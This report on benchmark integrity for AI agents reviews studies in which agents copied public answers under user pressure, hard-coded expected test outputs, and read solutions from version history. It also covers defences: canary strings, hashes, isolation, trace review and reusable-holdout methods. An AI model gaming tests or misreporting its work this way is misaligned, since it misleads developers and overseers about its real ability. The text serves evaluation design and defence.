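An agent can also raise its score during the run, without help from its developers. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) first studied this with a small exercise based on census records. An agent had to write a program that sorted people into two groups. The agent had 600 records to learn from and 200 public ones for measuring progress, with the right answers included. Another 200 records were hidden. After each attempt, a simulated user reported the public score and asked for a better one.

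The researchers ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 five times each. In all ten runs, the model used the public answers as a shortcut and reached 100% accuracy on the public records, while accuracy on the hidden records stayed near 81%. GPT-5.4 first took the shortcut after 1.4 rounds on average, and Opus 4.6 after 3.6.

The full benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 tasks adapted from machine-learning competitions and involving tables, text or images. Each of 13 agents attempted every task three times, for a total of 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds each. Of these runs, 403 (30%) were exploitative, meaning that the agent used the public answers to raise the public score in at least one round. (The paper's conclusion gives 462 instead of 403, with no explanation.) Exploitative runs occurred on every task and with 12 of the 13 agents, and they made up 97% of GPT-5.4's runs. In most exploitative rounds,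 the agent either copied the answers or trained its program on them.

GPT-5.4 also judged which rounds were exploitative. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 197 of 214 rounds, and 15 of its 17 errors were missed exploits, so the true number of exploitative rounds is probably higher than it counted. Agents that scored well on the hidden data exploited more often, but the 13 agents came from four families, so this may partly reflect how particular companies train their models.

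The user's tone made a difference. Chen and colleagues varied it for four agents on three tasks, which gives 12 runs per row:

| User's tone | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 25% | 19.7 |
| Insistent | 58% | 8.2 |
| Angry (the standard setting) | 75% | 4.1 |
| Abusive | 42% | 12.2 |

An explicit rule had a larger effect. With the standard prompt, all 12 runs were exploitative. A reminder that the public answers belonged to a held-out test reduced this to 9 runs, and a rule against using them for training, tuning or prediction reduced it to 1. With so few runs, the true rate under the rule could still be more than a third, but the fall from 12 to 1 is far too large to be chance. This suggests that much of the behaviour came from unclear instructions, as the user had asked for a higher public score and the agents did raise it. A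 shop that tells its agent to raise the refund pass rate should also tell it which data it may not use, and preferably keep the answers out of its reach.

### From an exposed answer to a misleading score

An agent that can reach an answer doesn't always use it, and using it doesn't always change the score. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, separate these in an audit of 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks. They look for three things in each run:

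1. **Expose.** The test makes an answer, or some control over the score, available when it shouldn't.
2. **Exploit.** The agent uses this to get or improve its score.
3. **Mislead.** The score overstates the ability that the test is supposed to measure.

If the customer-service agent opens a file containing the £40 answer but works out the refund from the policy anyway, the score isn't misleading. A score can mislead even without an exploit, as in one case where the grader gave full marks to an empty submission.

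Shao and colleagues measure the inflation by subtracting the score an agent gets without the shortcut from the score it gets with it, on the same task. They had a suitable comparison in only five cases, all scored from 0 to 1:

| What went wrong | Inflation |
|---|---|
| The grader accepted an empty submission | 1.00 |
| The scoring software had a loophole | 0.86 |
| Feedback revealed the target | 0.84 |
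| Generated tasks followed a predictable pattern | 0.62 |
| Agents could find a published solution | 0.45 |

These examples show how bad the problem can get, not how bad it is on average. The loophole and feedback cases come from another benchmark, EdgeBench, and Shao and colleagues constructed the predictable pattern themselves. The last figure comes from comparing runs that closely followed a published solution with runs that didn't, which is weaker evidence than repeating the same runs without access to the solution.

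Agents succeeded in 494 of 960 runs on Frontier Science, a benchmark of research problems. The audit found misleading scores in 67% of those successful runs, mostly because agents had found the paper behind a problem and copied its solution. AutoLab had a similar rate, 24 of 36. No other benchmark exceeded 22%, and five test sets had no misleading scores. For five of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, Shao and colleagues had selected traces that already looked suspicious, so those rates can't be applied to the benchmarks as a whole. The language model that judged the traces also made mistakes. When people labelled 53 Frontier Science traces by hand, they found that the model had caught 29 of the 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 runs in which the agent had worked out its own.

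### When hidden tests are just harder

Shao and colleagues compare scores on the same task, so the task's difficulty doesn't affect their measure of inflation. But the gap between public and hidden test scores comes from different tasks, and a difference in difficulty can make it large even if nobody has tuned an agent to the public test.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found this problem with *SpecBench*, in which agents write 30 substantial programs, from a small data reader to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. All the models scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden test scores was larger for bigger programs, and the 90th-percentile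 gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in code size.

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving the goal behind it. They argue that the written specification requires the combinations and that a reference program passes both sets of tests. This shows that the hidden tests are fair, but not that they are as easy as the visible ones. An honest programmer who ran out of time might also write features that work separately but fail together.

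Two of their examples show how different the causes can be. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features didn't share the information they needed. Zhao and colleagues accept that this wasn't deliberate. In another run, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, produced a program that stored the expected answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. This is close to the table of answers that Kapoor and colleagues had imagined. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program selected the version with the higher visible score. Overall, deliberate exploits were rare, and failures to combine features were much more common.

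The researchers then added combined-feature tests to the visible set. The database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could build the combinations once it had tests for them. The compiler's gap grew by 25 points, and several other gaps hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues think the unchanged gaps show that some combinations are hard to build. That is plausible, but the visible set still contained the easy tests, which would have kept its score high anyway.

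### What a public-hidden gap can show

The clearest evidence of tuning comes from tasks split at random into public and hidden sets, because the two sets are equally hard on average. In the census exercise, the public and hidden records came from the same random sample. The 19-point gap was nearly seven times the standard error, so neither chance nor a difference in difficulty can explain it.

If the hidden tasks come from a different source than the developers' own tasks, developers can compare the gap between the agent's scores on the two sets before and after they work on it. Before the search in *HarnessCompass*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.2 points lower on the search tasks than on the unseen ones, and afterwards it scored 2.4 points higher. The final gap alone would suggest a little tuning, but it understates the 4.6-point change because the unseen tasks were slightly easier to begin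 with. Even that change is only a hint of tuning, because judging by the published totals, roughly a tenth of the tasks were search tasks, and a few lucky passes among them could account for it. The shop could make the same comparison by running its agent on both sets of conversations before the developers start work and again afterwards.

A small gap between public and hidden scores doesn't rule out tuning. On a task that involved rewriting Russian text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the public answers and scored 100% on the public data and 97% on the hidden data. When the rule against using the answers stopped it from copying, it scored 97% on both. The gap was only 3 points because the model scored so high without copying. In LiveMath, the hidden questions had the same flaw that the tuned harness exploited, so tuning raised both scores.

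New tasks of a different kind can detect tuning that a hidden set of similar tasks would miss. Nadgir and colleagues tried this with CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95% on it. They found shortcuts in 20 of its 45 hardest tasks and built a repaired version with 39 tasks. They then ran 12 configurations of OpenAI's Codex on the repaired version and on 19 new tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, which the original didn't cover. The average score was 94.0% on the repaired version and 90.8% on the new tasks, a difference of less than one task out of 19. Nineteen tasks are too few to rule out modest tuning, but an agent that had only learned the original benchmark's quirks would have done far worse on them.

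## How hidden test sets are protected

Suppose a colleague of the shop's developers writes a set of secret customer conversations, including the one about the kettle. The model may already have trained on similar text, the agent may find the answers during a run, and the published results may reveal the tasks afterwards. No single safeguard prevents all three problems, so test holders combine several.

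### New tasks and marker strings

The colleague should write new conversations rather than copy existing ones from a support forum, because a model may have trained on anything public. New tasks prevent contamination only until someone publishes them or sends them to a company that trains on them.

Writing hundreds of tasks is slow, so some test makers look for existing material that models are unlikely to have seen. SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, consists of 1,865 programming tasks taken from real projects. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, most of the code has a copyleft licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Scale hopes the licence will deter AI companies from training on the code. This protection is weak because the code is still on public websites, and OpenAI found some leaks in the public tasks. The other 276 tasks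 come from the private code of 18 startups, which is much better protected.

Test makers can also add a marker string (often called a canary) to every hidden item. The marker is a rare piece of text with no other use. AI companies can filter out training data that contains it, and if a model can reproduce it, the model has probably trained on something that contained it. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) use a marker in a benchmark that tests whether agents treat job applicants, borrowers and patients differently depending on their names. They put the marker on the hidden items only, so that they can use the public items to measure how often the detection method raises false alarms.

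However, the marker also appears in the benchmark's public code repository, so a model that repeats it may have learned it there. A second, unpublished marker would avoid this problem. A model that can't repeat the marker may still have seen the tasks, because someone could have deleted the marker or paraphrased the text.

### Hashes and outside audits

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character changes the hash. If the colleague publishes the hash of her test file before the first run, anyone who later sees the file can check that she didn't swap in easier tasks.

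AgentFairBench uses hashes to let outsiders audit its hidden items. Its public manifest gives the number of items, their mix of subjects and difficulty, the rules for constructing them, a hash for each item and a hash for the whole file. Morla and colleagues write that an outsider can use the manifest to confirm, without seeing any items, that the hidden set existed before any agent took the test, that it has the stated composition, and that nobody has replaced it since.

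The claim about composition is too strong, because someone who sees only the hashes can't tell whether they belong to job applications or to blank pages. A trusted auditor can check by opening the items and recomputing the hashes. Everyone else has to wait until the maintainers retire the set and publish it. The hashes also don't prove that the maintainers used these items in a particular run. Morla and colleagues acknowledge that the hashes don't show whether the items are any good either. They asked one practitioner in each field to review the profiles, and the reviewers agreed with 40 of the 48 difficulty labels.

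An outsider could instead pick ten hidden items at random for the holder to reveal, then read them and recompute their hashes. If a fifth of all the items are faulty, the sample has about an 89% chance of including at least one of them. The holder then has to replace the ten revealed items.

Hashes can also give away short answers. If the colleague published a hash of the text "£40", a developer could hash every amount up to £1,000 and find the match within a second. To prevent this, she can add a long random string to each item before hashing it, and keep the string secret until she reveals the item.

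A hash is useful even if the tasks aren't secret. *ClawProBench* (Xiao, 2026) identifies its "frozen holdout" of 68 workplace tasks by a dated label and hashes, so that results from different months refer to the same test. Each result must also be reported with the versions of the harness and grader. Freezing the tasks keeps them unchanged but doesn't hide them, so people can still tune an agent to them. Xiao doesn't claim to remove this risk, but proposes labels showing how exposed each release is.

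### A public generator with a secret seed

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) generates its hidden tasks with a public program instead of storing them. The benchmark covers 41 kinds of problem in electrical engineering. In one, the agent receives the voltage and impedances of a network and has to calculate the largest current that a short circuit could cause. Each kind has one public example. The program generates the hidden ones from a private seed, a number that determines all of the program's random choices. Anyone can read the program, but only someone with the seed can reproduce the hidden tasks.

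The shop could similarly use a generator that selects an item, a price, a delivery date and a refund period, then calculates the right refund. One seed might produce a £23 lamp that arrived 41 days ago, and another a £90 chair that arrived yesterday.

For each hidden task, the power-systems generator works as follows:

1. It takes the public example and redraws the numbers. Related facts change together, so if it moves a fault on a power line, it also changes the sensor readings and the customers' complaints.
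2. A reference program solves the new task, and the grader checks that the solution meets every constraint.
3. The generator makes small changes to the solution. If one of them scores higher, the reference solution wasn't the best, so the generator discards the task and draws again.

Trashchenkov tested this with eight versions of each of the 41 kinds of task. All 328 versions had a valid solution, and for 40 of the kinds, all eight versions were different. The exception was a task in which the agent locates a fault. It had so few possible locations that only four of the eight versions were distinct, and a developer could list every possible answer in advance, whatever the seed.

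This design lets outsiders inspect how the tasks are made, and a fresh set takes almost no work to make. But developers can also use the generator to make unlimited practice tasks, and any flaw in it, like the telltale answer option in LiveMath, will recur with every seed. The public code also includes the reference programs, which a developer could copy into a harness. The harness might then solve the hidden tasks with little help from the model, because the seed hides only the numbers.

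Trashchenkov ran three agents on one public and one hidden task of each kind. On a scale from 0 to 1, Codex averaged 0.973 on the public tasks and 0.995 on the hidden ones, Cursor 0.973 and 1.000, and OpenCode 0.951 and 0.973. These scores show no sign of tuning to the public tasks, but the benchmark was new, so developers had had little opportunity for it.

The hidden tasks exposed a bug in the grader. In one task, all three agents located a fault in the same place, but the answer the grader counted as correct contradicted the task's sensor readings. The automatic checks had missed the bug because the reference program shared code with the grader and so had the same bug. Trashchenkov now suspects a task is faulty whenever every agent fails it in the same way. A test holder can apply this rule without showing the task to anyone, but it works less well on very hard tests, where many tasks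 are too hard for any agent.

### Public, semi-private and private sets

Most test makers divide their tasks by who may see them. SWE-bench Pro has three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | Best score on Scale's boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | 61.5% |
| Commercial | 276 | Private code from 18 startups | 51.5% |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Not published |

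Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 has the best score on both boards. The commercial figures come from Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents and copied them from Scale's board in September 2026. Many of the newest models aren't on either board. Developers also report their own results on the public set, such as the 89.9% that Morph lists for Claude Opus 5.5, but each uses its own harness.

Public scores have risen very quickly. According to OpenAI, the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public set in eight months. A comparable hidden score would help show how much of that was real progress. For four models, Morph gives a public and a commercial score from the same family of harness:

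| Model | Public | Commercial | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 points |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 points |

The startups' code may be harder, which would lower every model's score. But greater difficulty alone should affect the models about equally, and GPT-5.4 lost 11 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, a difference only just outside the margin of error. Tuning or contamination could explain this, or GPT-5.4 may be worse at this kind of code.

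Some of the larger drops in Morph's table are misleading. Morph compares GPT-5's 41.8% on the public set with 14.9% on the commercial set, a fall of 27 points. But Scale Labs originally reported that GPT-5's score fell from 23.1% to 14.9%, or 8 points. The higher public score probably comes from a later run with looser limits, since Scale allowed some runs 50 turns and others 250.

The held-out set would make a better comparison, because it comes from the same kind of projects as the public set. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), who created SWE-bench Pro, set it aside to check for overfitting later. Scale doesn't plan to put the results on its public leaderboards, although one total per model would reveal very little about the tasks. Even this set isn't completely protected, because the solutions are in public code.

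ARC Prize divides its hidden tasks into two sets. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, whose providers receive the tasks. It uses the private set, which only a few trusted parties can see, to decide its competition. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, each hidden set has 120 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 also has 25 public games, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

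In ARC Prize's verified tests, which use the semi-private set, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 100% in the other. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set with a small model. These scores can't be compared because both the agents and the tasks were different.

ARC Prize monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores, and its policy is to treat a narrowing gap as a warning that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier. But the public games in ARC-AGI-3 are harder than the semi-private ones, so a leak there would widen the gap. The gap also narrows, even without a leak, whenever an agent gets nearly everything right on both sets.

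When outside teams submit an agent for ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize accepts the score only if the public and semi-private results are within 3 points of each other. If an agent solves half the tasks, the standard error on the 120 semi-private tasks alone is about 4.6 points, so the rule could reject many honest entries. The limits for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3 are looser, at 10 and 15 points.

### Keeping answers away from the agent

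Before a hidden test, developers should hand over a fixed version of the agent, including its prompts, tools and settings, so that they can't change it in response to what they learn during the run. This doesn't undo earlier tuning. They also can't completely freeze a model that runs on another company's servers, because that company may update the software without changing the model's name.

The answers and the grader must be kept where the agent can't reach them. Trashchenkov removes both from the files the agent receives, and argues that telling an agent not to look is no safeguard, since nothing forces it to obey. In AgentPressureBench, such a rule prevented most exploits but not all. The agent in Trashchenkov's benchmark still works in a separate folder on the same computer as the grader, so it could find the grader by searching the whole disk. For any competitive use, Trashchenkov recommends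 containers, which give each run its own isolated file system.

SWE-bench Pro's containers held the answers because they included each project's full version history, with the correct repair in it. Morph cites a report from March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 used this history in 21% of 100 tasks when run in a harness called mini-swe-agent. The maintainers fixed the problem within a week. But the four models in the table above ran in the same harness, and Scale hasn't said whether it used the fixed version, so some of those scores may be too high.

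Agents can also look up answers online. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reviewed its own tests and found that agents mostly used the internet to install software. In cybersecurity tests, they also read documentation and looked up the factors of large numbers. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* sets out the rules it adopted in response:

- Coding tests run fully offline.
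- In cyber tests, agents may install software packages and visit specific approved websites.

These rules block most lookups, but they may also make an agent seem less capable than it would be with normal internet access. CAISI plans to keep monitoring what agents try to reach. Network limits can also keep hidden tasks from leaking out. ARC Prize turns off web search because a query could reveal a hidden task.

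Some shortcuts, such as writing a program that just returns the expected values for the visible tests, don't need the internet. CAISI suggests adding hidden checks with different values and, before scoring the agent's work, restoring any test files it could have edited.

CAISI also found that its written rules didn't match what it considered fair. In one cyber test, the rules barred agents from looking up "any additional information" about a security flaw, but CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download and study the affected program. The new rule allows this but forbids looking up analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. CAISI recommends marking runs that break such rules as failures, since otherwise an agent could gain by ignoring them.

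### When the provider receives every prompt

Isolation can't keep the tasks from a provider that runs the model on its own servers. ARC Prize deals with this mainly through contracts. Every provider whose model it tests has to agree to zero data retention, meaning it won't store the prompts. ARC Prize also signs confidentiality agreements where they apply. If someone manipulates a result, ARC Prize may remove the score, announce that it was invalid and ban the party from future tests. Contracts are a good defence against careless storage, but ARC Prize can't see inside a provider's servers, so it might never detect a deliberate breach. It accepts that some tasks may leak over time, which is why it calls the set semi-private.

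Secure computing could reduce the need for trust. Some processors can run software in a protected area with encrypted memory and issue a signed statement of which software is running. In principle, the provider could load its model and the tester could load the tasks, and neither would see the other's secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum's pilot of double-blind evaluations has a similar goal. The provider still has to agree to run its model this way, and both sides have to trust the hardware maker. Contracts are therefore more practical for a small team.

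A team can keep its test tasks from a model's provider by running the model on its own computers, if the weights are downloadable. Generated tasks also help, because the numbers from one round are of little use in the next. The provider could still learn the general form of the tasks, but that form is already public for a generator like Trashchenkov's.

### A frozen analysis on sealed data

In some fields, the model never has to see the hidden data. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can analyse particle-physics experiments. It uses two practices from physicists, who often fix their method before looking at the decisive data, and who add artificial signals of known size to check that the method finds them.

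The test has four stages:

1. The agent receives a task, such as measuring the mass of the Higgs boson, along with a public dataset and a standard simulation of the detector. It has up to seven and a half hours and may look up published methods online.
2. It delivers a program that carries out the whole analysis.
3. The testers freeze the program and run it offline on 10 to 40 sealed datasets, depending on the task. Each one has its own hidden true values, and the simulated detector behaves differently in different datasets.
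4. They compare the results with the true values and with an expert analysis of the same data.

The accepted mass of the Higgs boson is about 125 GeV (a unit of particle mass). In one sealed dataset it might be 115, so a program that simply reports 125 will be wrong. A program the agent has tuned to the public dataset will also do badly on many of the others. The sealed data never go to the model, so its provider never receives them.

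The number of particle collisions in a dataset could otherwise hint at whether it contains a signal, so Novák and colleagues randomly vary the amount of background by more than the size of the signal.

For a single measurement, the basic penalty is

ln(σ / σ_ref) + ½(z² − 1),

where σ is the uncertainty that the agent's program reports, σ_ref is the experts' uncertainty, and z is the program's error divided by σ. Suppose the true mass is 115 and the experts' uncertainty is 0.2:

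| The program reports | z | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 115.2 ± 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 115.4 ± 0.2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 125 ± 0.2 | 50 | About 1,250 |
| 125 ± 10 | 1 | 3.9 |

A program can't avoid a penalty by understating its uncertainty or by reporting a huge one. The testers average the penalties over the datasets, add to the result if the errors are all in the same direction, and deduct for faults in the method. The score falls exponentially as the total penalty grows.

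To check the scoring, they wrote nine deliberately flawed submissions, most of which were the expert analysis with one change. On the main Higgs task, a submission that always reported a remembered value scored less than 1% of the experts' score, and one that understated its uncertainties scored 34%. But one that tripled its uncertainties still scored 88%, so the scoring penalizes some faults much more than others. They also tested the isolation with ten hostile programs that tried, for example, to read the true values, open a network connection or write files outside the permitted folder.

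Among real agents, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60% of the experts' score, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. Results varied widely between sessions. On the main Higgs task, Opus 5.5 averaged 49%, but its best session reached 89%.

Unlike Trashchenkov, the HEP-Ex-Bench team keeps secret the code that builds its hidden data. This prevents developers from practising on it, but also prevents outsiders from inspecting it for flaws. The team will score new programs on the same sealed datasets on request, so a developer who asked often enough could tune a program to them. The method also works only for agents that produce a reusable program. It would suit an agent that writes the shop's refund software, but not one that talks to customers, because that agent's model has to read each hidden conversation.

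### What the test holder publishes

Each published result can reveal something about the tasks, so test holders limit how often developers may submit and what feedback they get. ARC Prize tells model providers that its tests are not a development tool and that providers shouldn't expect repeated rounds of feedback. The number of submissions a hidden test can safely receive depends on its size and how much each result reveals.

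Trashchenkov publishes only totals for the hidden tasks, because an agent's solution, or the grader's comments on it, would disclose the answer. This leaves developers with little idea of what to fix. HEP-Ex-Bench breaks the score down by kind of error instead of by task, which is a useful compromise. Developers can learn that their program understates its uncertainties without learning the true value in any dataset. This breakdown still helps them tune to the test, but less than a list of failed tasks would.

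Readers also need to know who ran the test. AgentFairBench labels a result "verified" if its maintainers ran the agent on the hidden items themselves, "trace-only" if they could only recompute the score from the submitted records, and "self-reported" if they did neither. Only verified results are protected against tuning. Morla and colleagues label all their own results self-reported, which is fair because verifying them would have meant checking their own work.

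The test holder should also read the traces for signs of cheating. CAISI uses language models for this. At first the models flagged too much, such as every internet search, and CAISI had people check the flags and refine the instructions. It combines the verdicts of several models, and found that the models did better when given examples of what to flag and what to ignore.

The reviewers also became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solutions. But if the reviewing model runs on another company's servers, that company receives the hidden test's tasks and answers together. The test holder should run the reviewer on its own computers or have a retention agreement with that company too.

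Publishing the traces would let outsiders check the review. When people discovered that agents could read answers in the version history of SWE-bench tasks, they used the public logs to see which past results were affected. For hidden tests, CAISI suggests publishing the traces from a representative sample of tasks and keeping the rest secret.

### Replacing a worn-out test

Even a well-protected test eventually has to be replaced, because tasks leak, auditors find errors, or agents get nearly everything right. ARC Prize releases a new version about once a year so that leaked tasks matter less. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and has since audited SWE-bench Pro. In September, Scale released a second version of SWE-bench Pro's public set with 642 checked tasks, according to Morph. The operator of a generated test only needs a new seed, and Trashchenkov considers the old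 seed used up once its round has been disclosed.

Replacing the hidden tasks limits the damage from a leak but doesn't correct the scores agents have already received. It also makes progress harder to follow, since a fall from 80% to 70% may only mean that the new tasks are harder. Running the same frozen agent on both versions gives a rough measure of the difference in difficulty. The holder can publish the old tasks so that outsiders can check them against the hashes, and developers can add them to their regression tests.

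### A protocol for a small team

The shop could protect its own hidden test with one test holder, who doesn't work on the agent, and a few days of preparation:

1. **Write the tasks.** The test holder writes 300 new conversations. A second person works out each answer without seeing the key, and they resolve any differences.
2. **Split them at random.** Developers get 100, another 100 form the hidden test, and the last 100 stay in reserve. Near-copies of a conversation go into the same set. With 100 tasks and a pass rate of 80%, the standard error is 4 points, so this test can detect only large changes.
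3. **Mark and hash the hidden sets.** The test holder adds an unpublished marker to every item, appends a random string to each and computes the hashes. She sends these to someone outside the team, who keeps a dated copy.
4. **Agree on the rules.** Before the first run, the team writes down what the agent may access, how many versions the developers may submit, what they will learn from each result and when the test will retire.
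5. **Attack the test.** The test holder runs one agent that does nothing and another that tries to read the answer key, reach a blocked website and change the grader. She fixes whatever gets through.
6. **Freeze the agent.** The developers hand over the code, prompts, tools and settings, along with the exact model version if the provider offers one.
7. **Run it in isolation.** Each conversation gets a new container and a fresh copy of the database. The agent can reach only the model and a test version of the payment service. The grader runs elsewhere, after the agent has stopped.
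8. **Limit what providers keep.** The test holder gets a zero-retention agreement from every company whose model will read the tasks, including any model that plays the customer or reviews the traces. She records which company received which tasks, and when.
9. **Review the traces.** She reads every suspicious success and every task that all versions failed in the same way. Runs that broke the rules count as failures, and she removes faulty tasks for every version.
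10. **Report the total.** The developers receive one score with its margin of error, the number of versions submitted so far and the conditions of the run. The traces stay with the test holder.
11. **Retire the test on schedule, or at once after a leak.** She runs the current agent on the old set and the reserve set to compare their difficulty. She then gives the old conversations to the developers, lets the outsider check the hashes, and starts writing the next reserve.

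## How often a hidden test set can be reused

Even if the shop's test holder keeps every conversation secret, each score she reports reveals something about them, because it depends partly on which 100 conversations she wrote. Developers who keep the versions with the best scores will keep some that are no better than the rest but happen to suit those conversations.

### The best of many equal candidates

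If 10,000 agents each have a 50% chance of passing any task, and their results are independent, most will score within 5 points of 50% on the same hidden test of 100 tasks. But the highest score will be about 69% on average. The agent with that score would still pass only half of new tasks on average. Selecting the highest scorer is enough to produce this 19-point error, even when nobody has seen the tasks or tuned an agent to them.

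The table shows the expected best score for other numbers of equal candidates, again with a true pass rate of 50%:

| Candidates | Best score on 100 tasks | Best score on 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 52% |
| 100 | 62% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 56% |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates k, roughly as √(log k / n), where n is the number of tasks. Using ten times as many tasks cuts it by about two thirds.

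ARC Prize's original hidden test was about this size and had about this much use. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) write in *ARC Prize 2024* that the private set for ARC-AGI-1 had 100 tasks, hadn't changed since 2019, and had been used in four competitions. They estimate that participants had received "on the order of 10,000" scores from it, though the number may be higher, since the 2024 competition alone drew 17,789 entries. They call this a significant risk because each score could reveal a tiny amount about the hidden tasks.

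They don't estimate how much the scores were inflated. Comparing them with scores on ARC Prize's other task sets wouldn't show this reliably, because the sets seem to differ in difficulty. The 19 points in the example are a poor estimate too, since many of the real entries were presumably small variations on one another.

Similar agents inflate the best score less, because they get lucky on the same tasks. If two agents pass and fail exactly the same tasks, testing the second can't raise the best score. If every pair of the 10,000 agents had the same result on 85% of the tasks, instead of the 50% expected by chance, the best score would be about 60%, not 69%.

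*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. The paper calculates that, because of this similarity, about four times as many models can be tested on the same images before the scores become unreliable.

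### When developers learn from each score

The √(log k / n) formula assumes that developers choose all their candidates in advance. In practice they see a score, change something and submit again, which can make the inflation much worse.

Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a refund is due. A developer who knows nothing about refunds submits 200 sets of random answers and sees the score for each. About 90 sets score above 50%, with an average of 54%. She then answers each question the way most of those 90 sets did. Because each of those sets is right slightly more often than wrong, the majority answer is right more often than a typical set, and she gets nearly 80% of the hidden questions right. Submitting the best of the 200 sets would have given her about 64%. She would still get about 50% on new questions.

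In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) call this a boosting attack and show that it can inflate a score by an amount that grows as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the size of the test. To keep the error constant, the holder would therefore have to enlarge the test in proportion to the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on the scoring method of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle reported scores to five decimal places, which was precise enough for the attack to work. The leaderboard score was strongly inflated, but the final submission did no better than chance on the 8,000 answers that the leaderboard didn't use.

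Kaggle ranks the final submissions on a second hidden set, which protects the prizes but not the leaderboard. Chollet and colleagues recommend doing the same for ARC-AGI-2, with one hidden set for the running leaderboard and another for final scores, both larger than before. They write that this "eliminates the risk" of overfitting to the final set, but that is true only if the holder uses the set once. A set used to decide a competition every year still leaks information, though far more slowly. Making the sets larger helps little, because going from 100 tasks to 120 reduces the typical error by only 9%.

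### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to answer many questions from one hidden set, or holdout. It relies on a second set that developers can see. For each candidate, their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. It computes the candidate's score on the visible set and on the hidden set.
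2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the visible score. The developers learn only that the hidden score is close to one they already knew.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The threshold also has random noise, so developers can't find the hidden score by approaching it gradually. If the shop's agent scored 82% on the visible conversations and 80% on the hidden ones, the developers would hear "82%". If they then tuned the agent and its visible score rose to 95% but its hidden score stayed at 80%, they would hear something like "79%" and would use up part of the budget.

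A question therefore counts toward the hidden set's limit only when the developers' visible score is misleading. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of misleading scores stays below that limit, which also depends on the set's size.

The experiment used random data with 10,000 visible and 10,000 hidden records, so no method could truly predict with better than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst used both sets to choose 500 of 10,000 meaningless variables and combined them into a predictor. With an ordinary hidden set, the predictor's reported accuracy was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within a few percentage points of the true accuracy.

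Agent tests are far too small for the formal guarantee. The theorem's formula requires about 1.4 million hidden tasks to keep the error within 10 points over 100 submissions, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend these settings for direct use, and their simulation used looser ones. But a 4-point threshold still wouldn't work for the shop. With 100 visible and 100 hidden conversations and a pass rate of 80%, the two scores would differ by more than 4 points nearly half the time by chance, so an honest team could exhaust its budget.

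### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own method needs no visible set. It gives up on scoring every submission and tracks only the best score so far. The holder chooses a step size, and publishes a new score only if it beats the published best by more than one step. Otherwise she repeats the old one. With a step of 5 points, the shop's developers might see this:

| Submission | Actual hidden score | Published score |
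|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 70% |
| 2 | 73% | 70% |
| 3 | 77% | 75% |
| 4 | 79% | 75% |
| 5 | 82% | 80% |

The holder rounds each new score to the nearest step. The published score can rise only about 20 times between 0% and 100%, however many versions the developers submit, so they learn almost nothing from most submissions. In the boosting attack, nearly all the random answer sets would get the same reply, so the developer couldn't tell which ones to combine. Blum and Hardt prove that the error grows no faster than the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the size of the test. At a fixed accuracy, the test therefore has to grow only with the logarithm of k.

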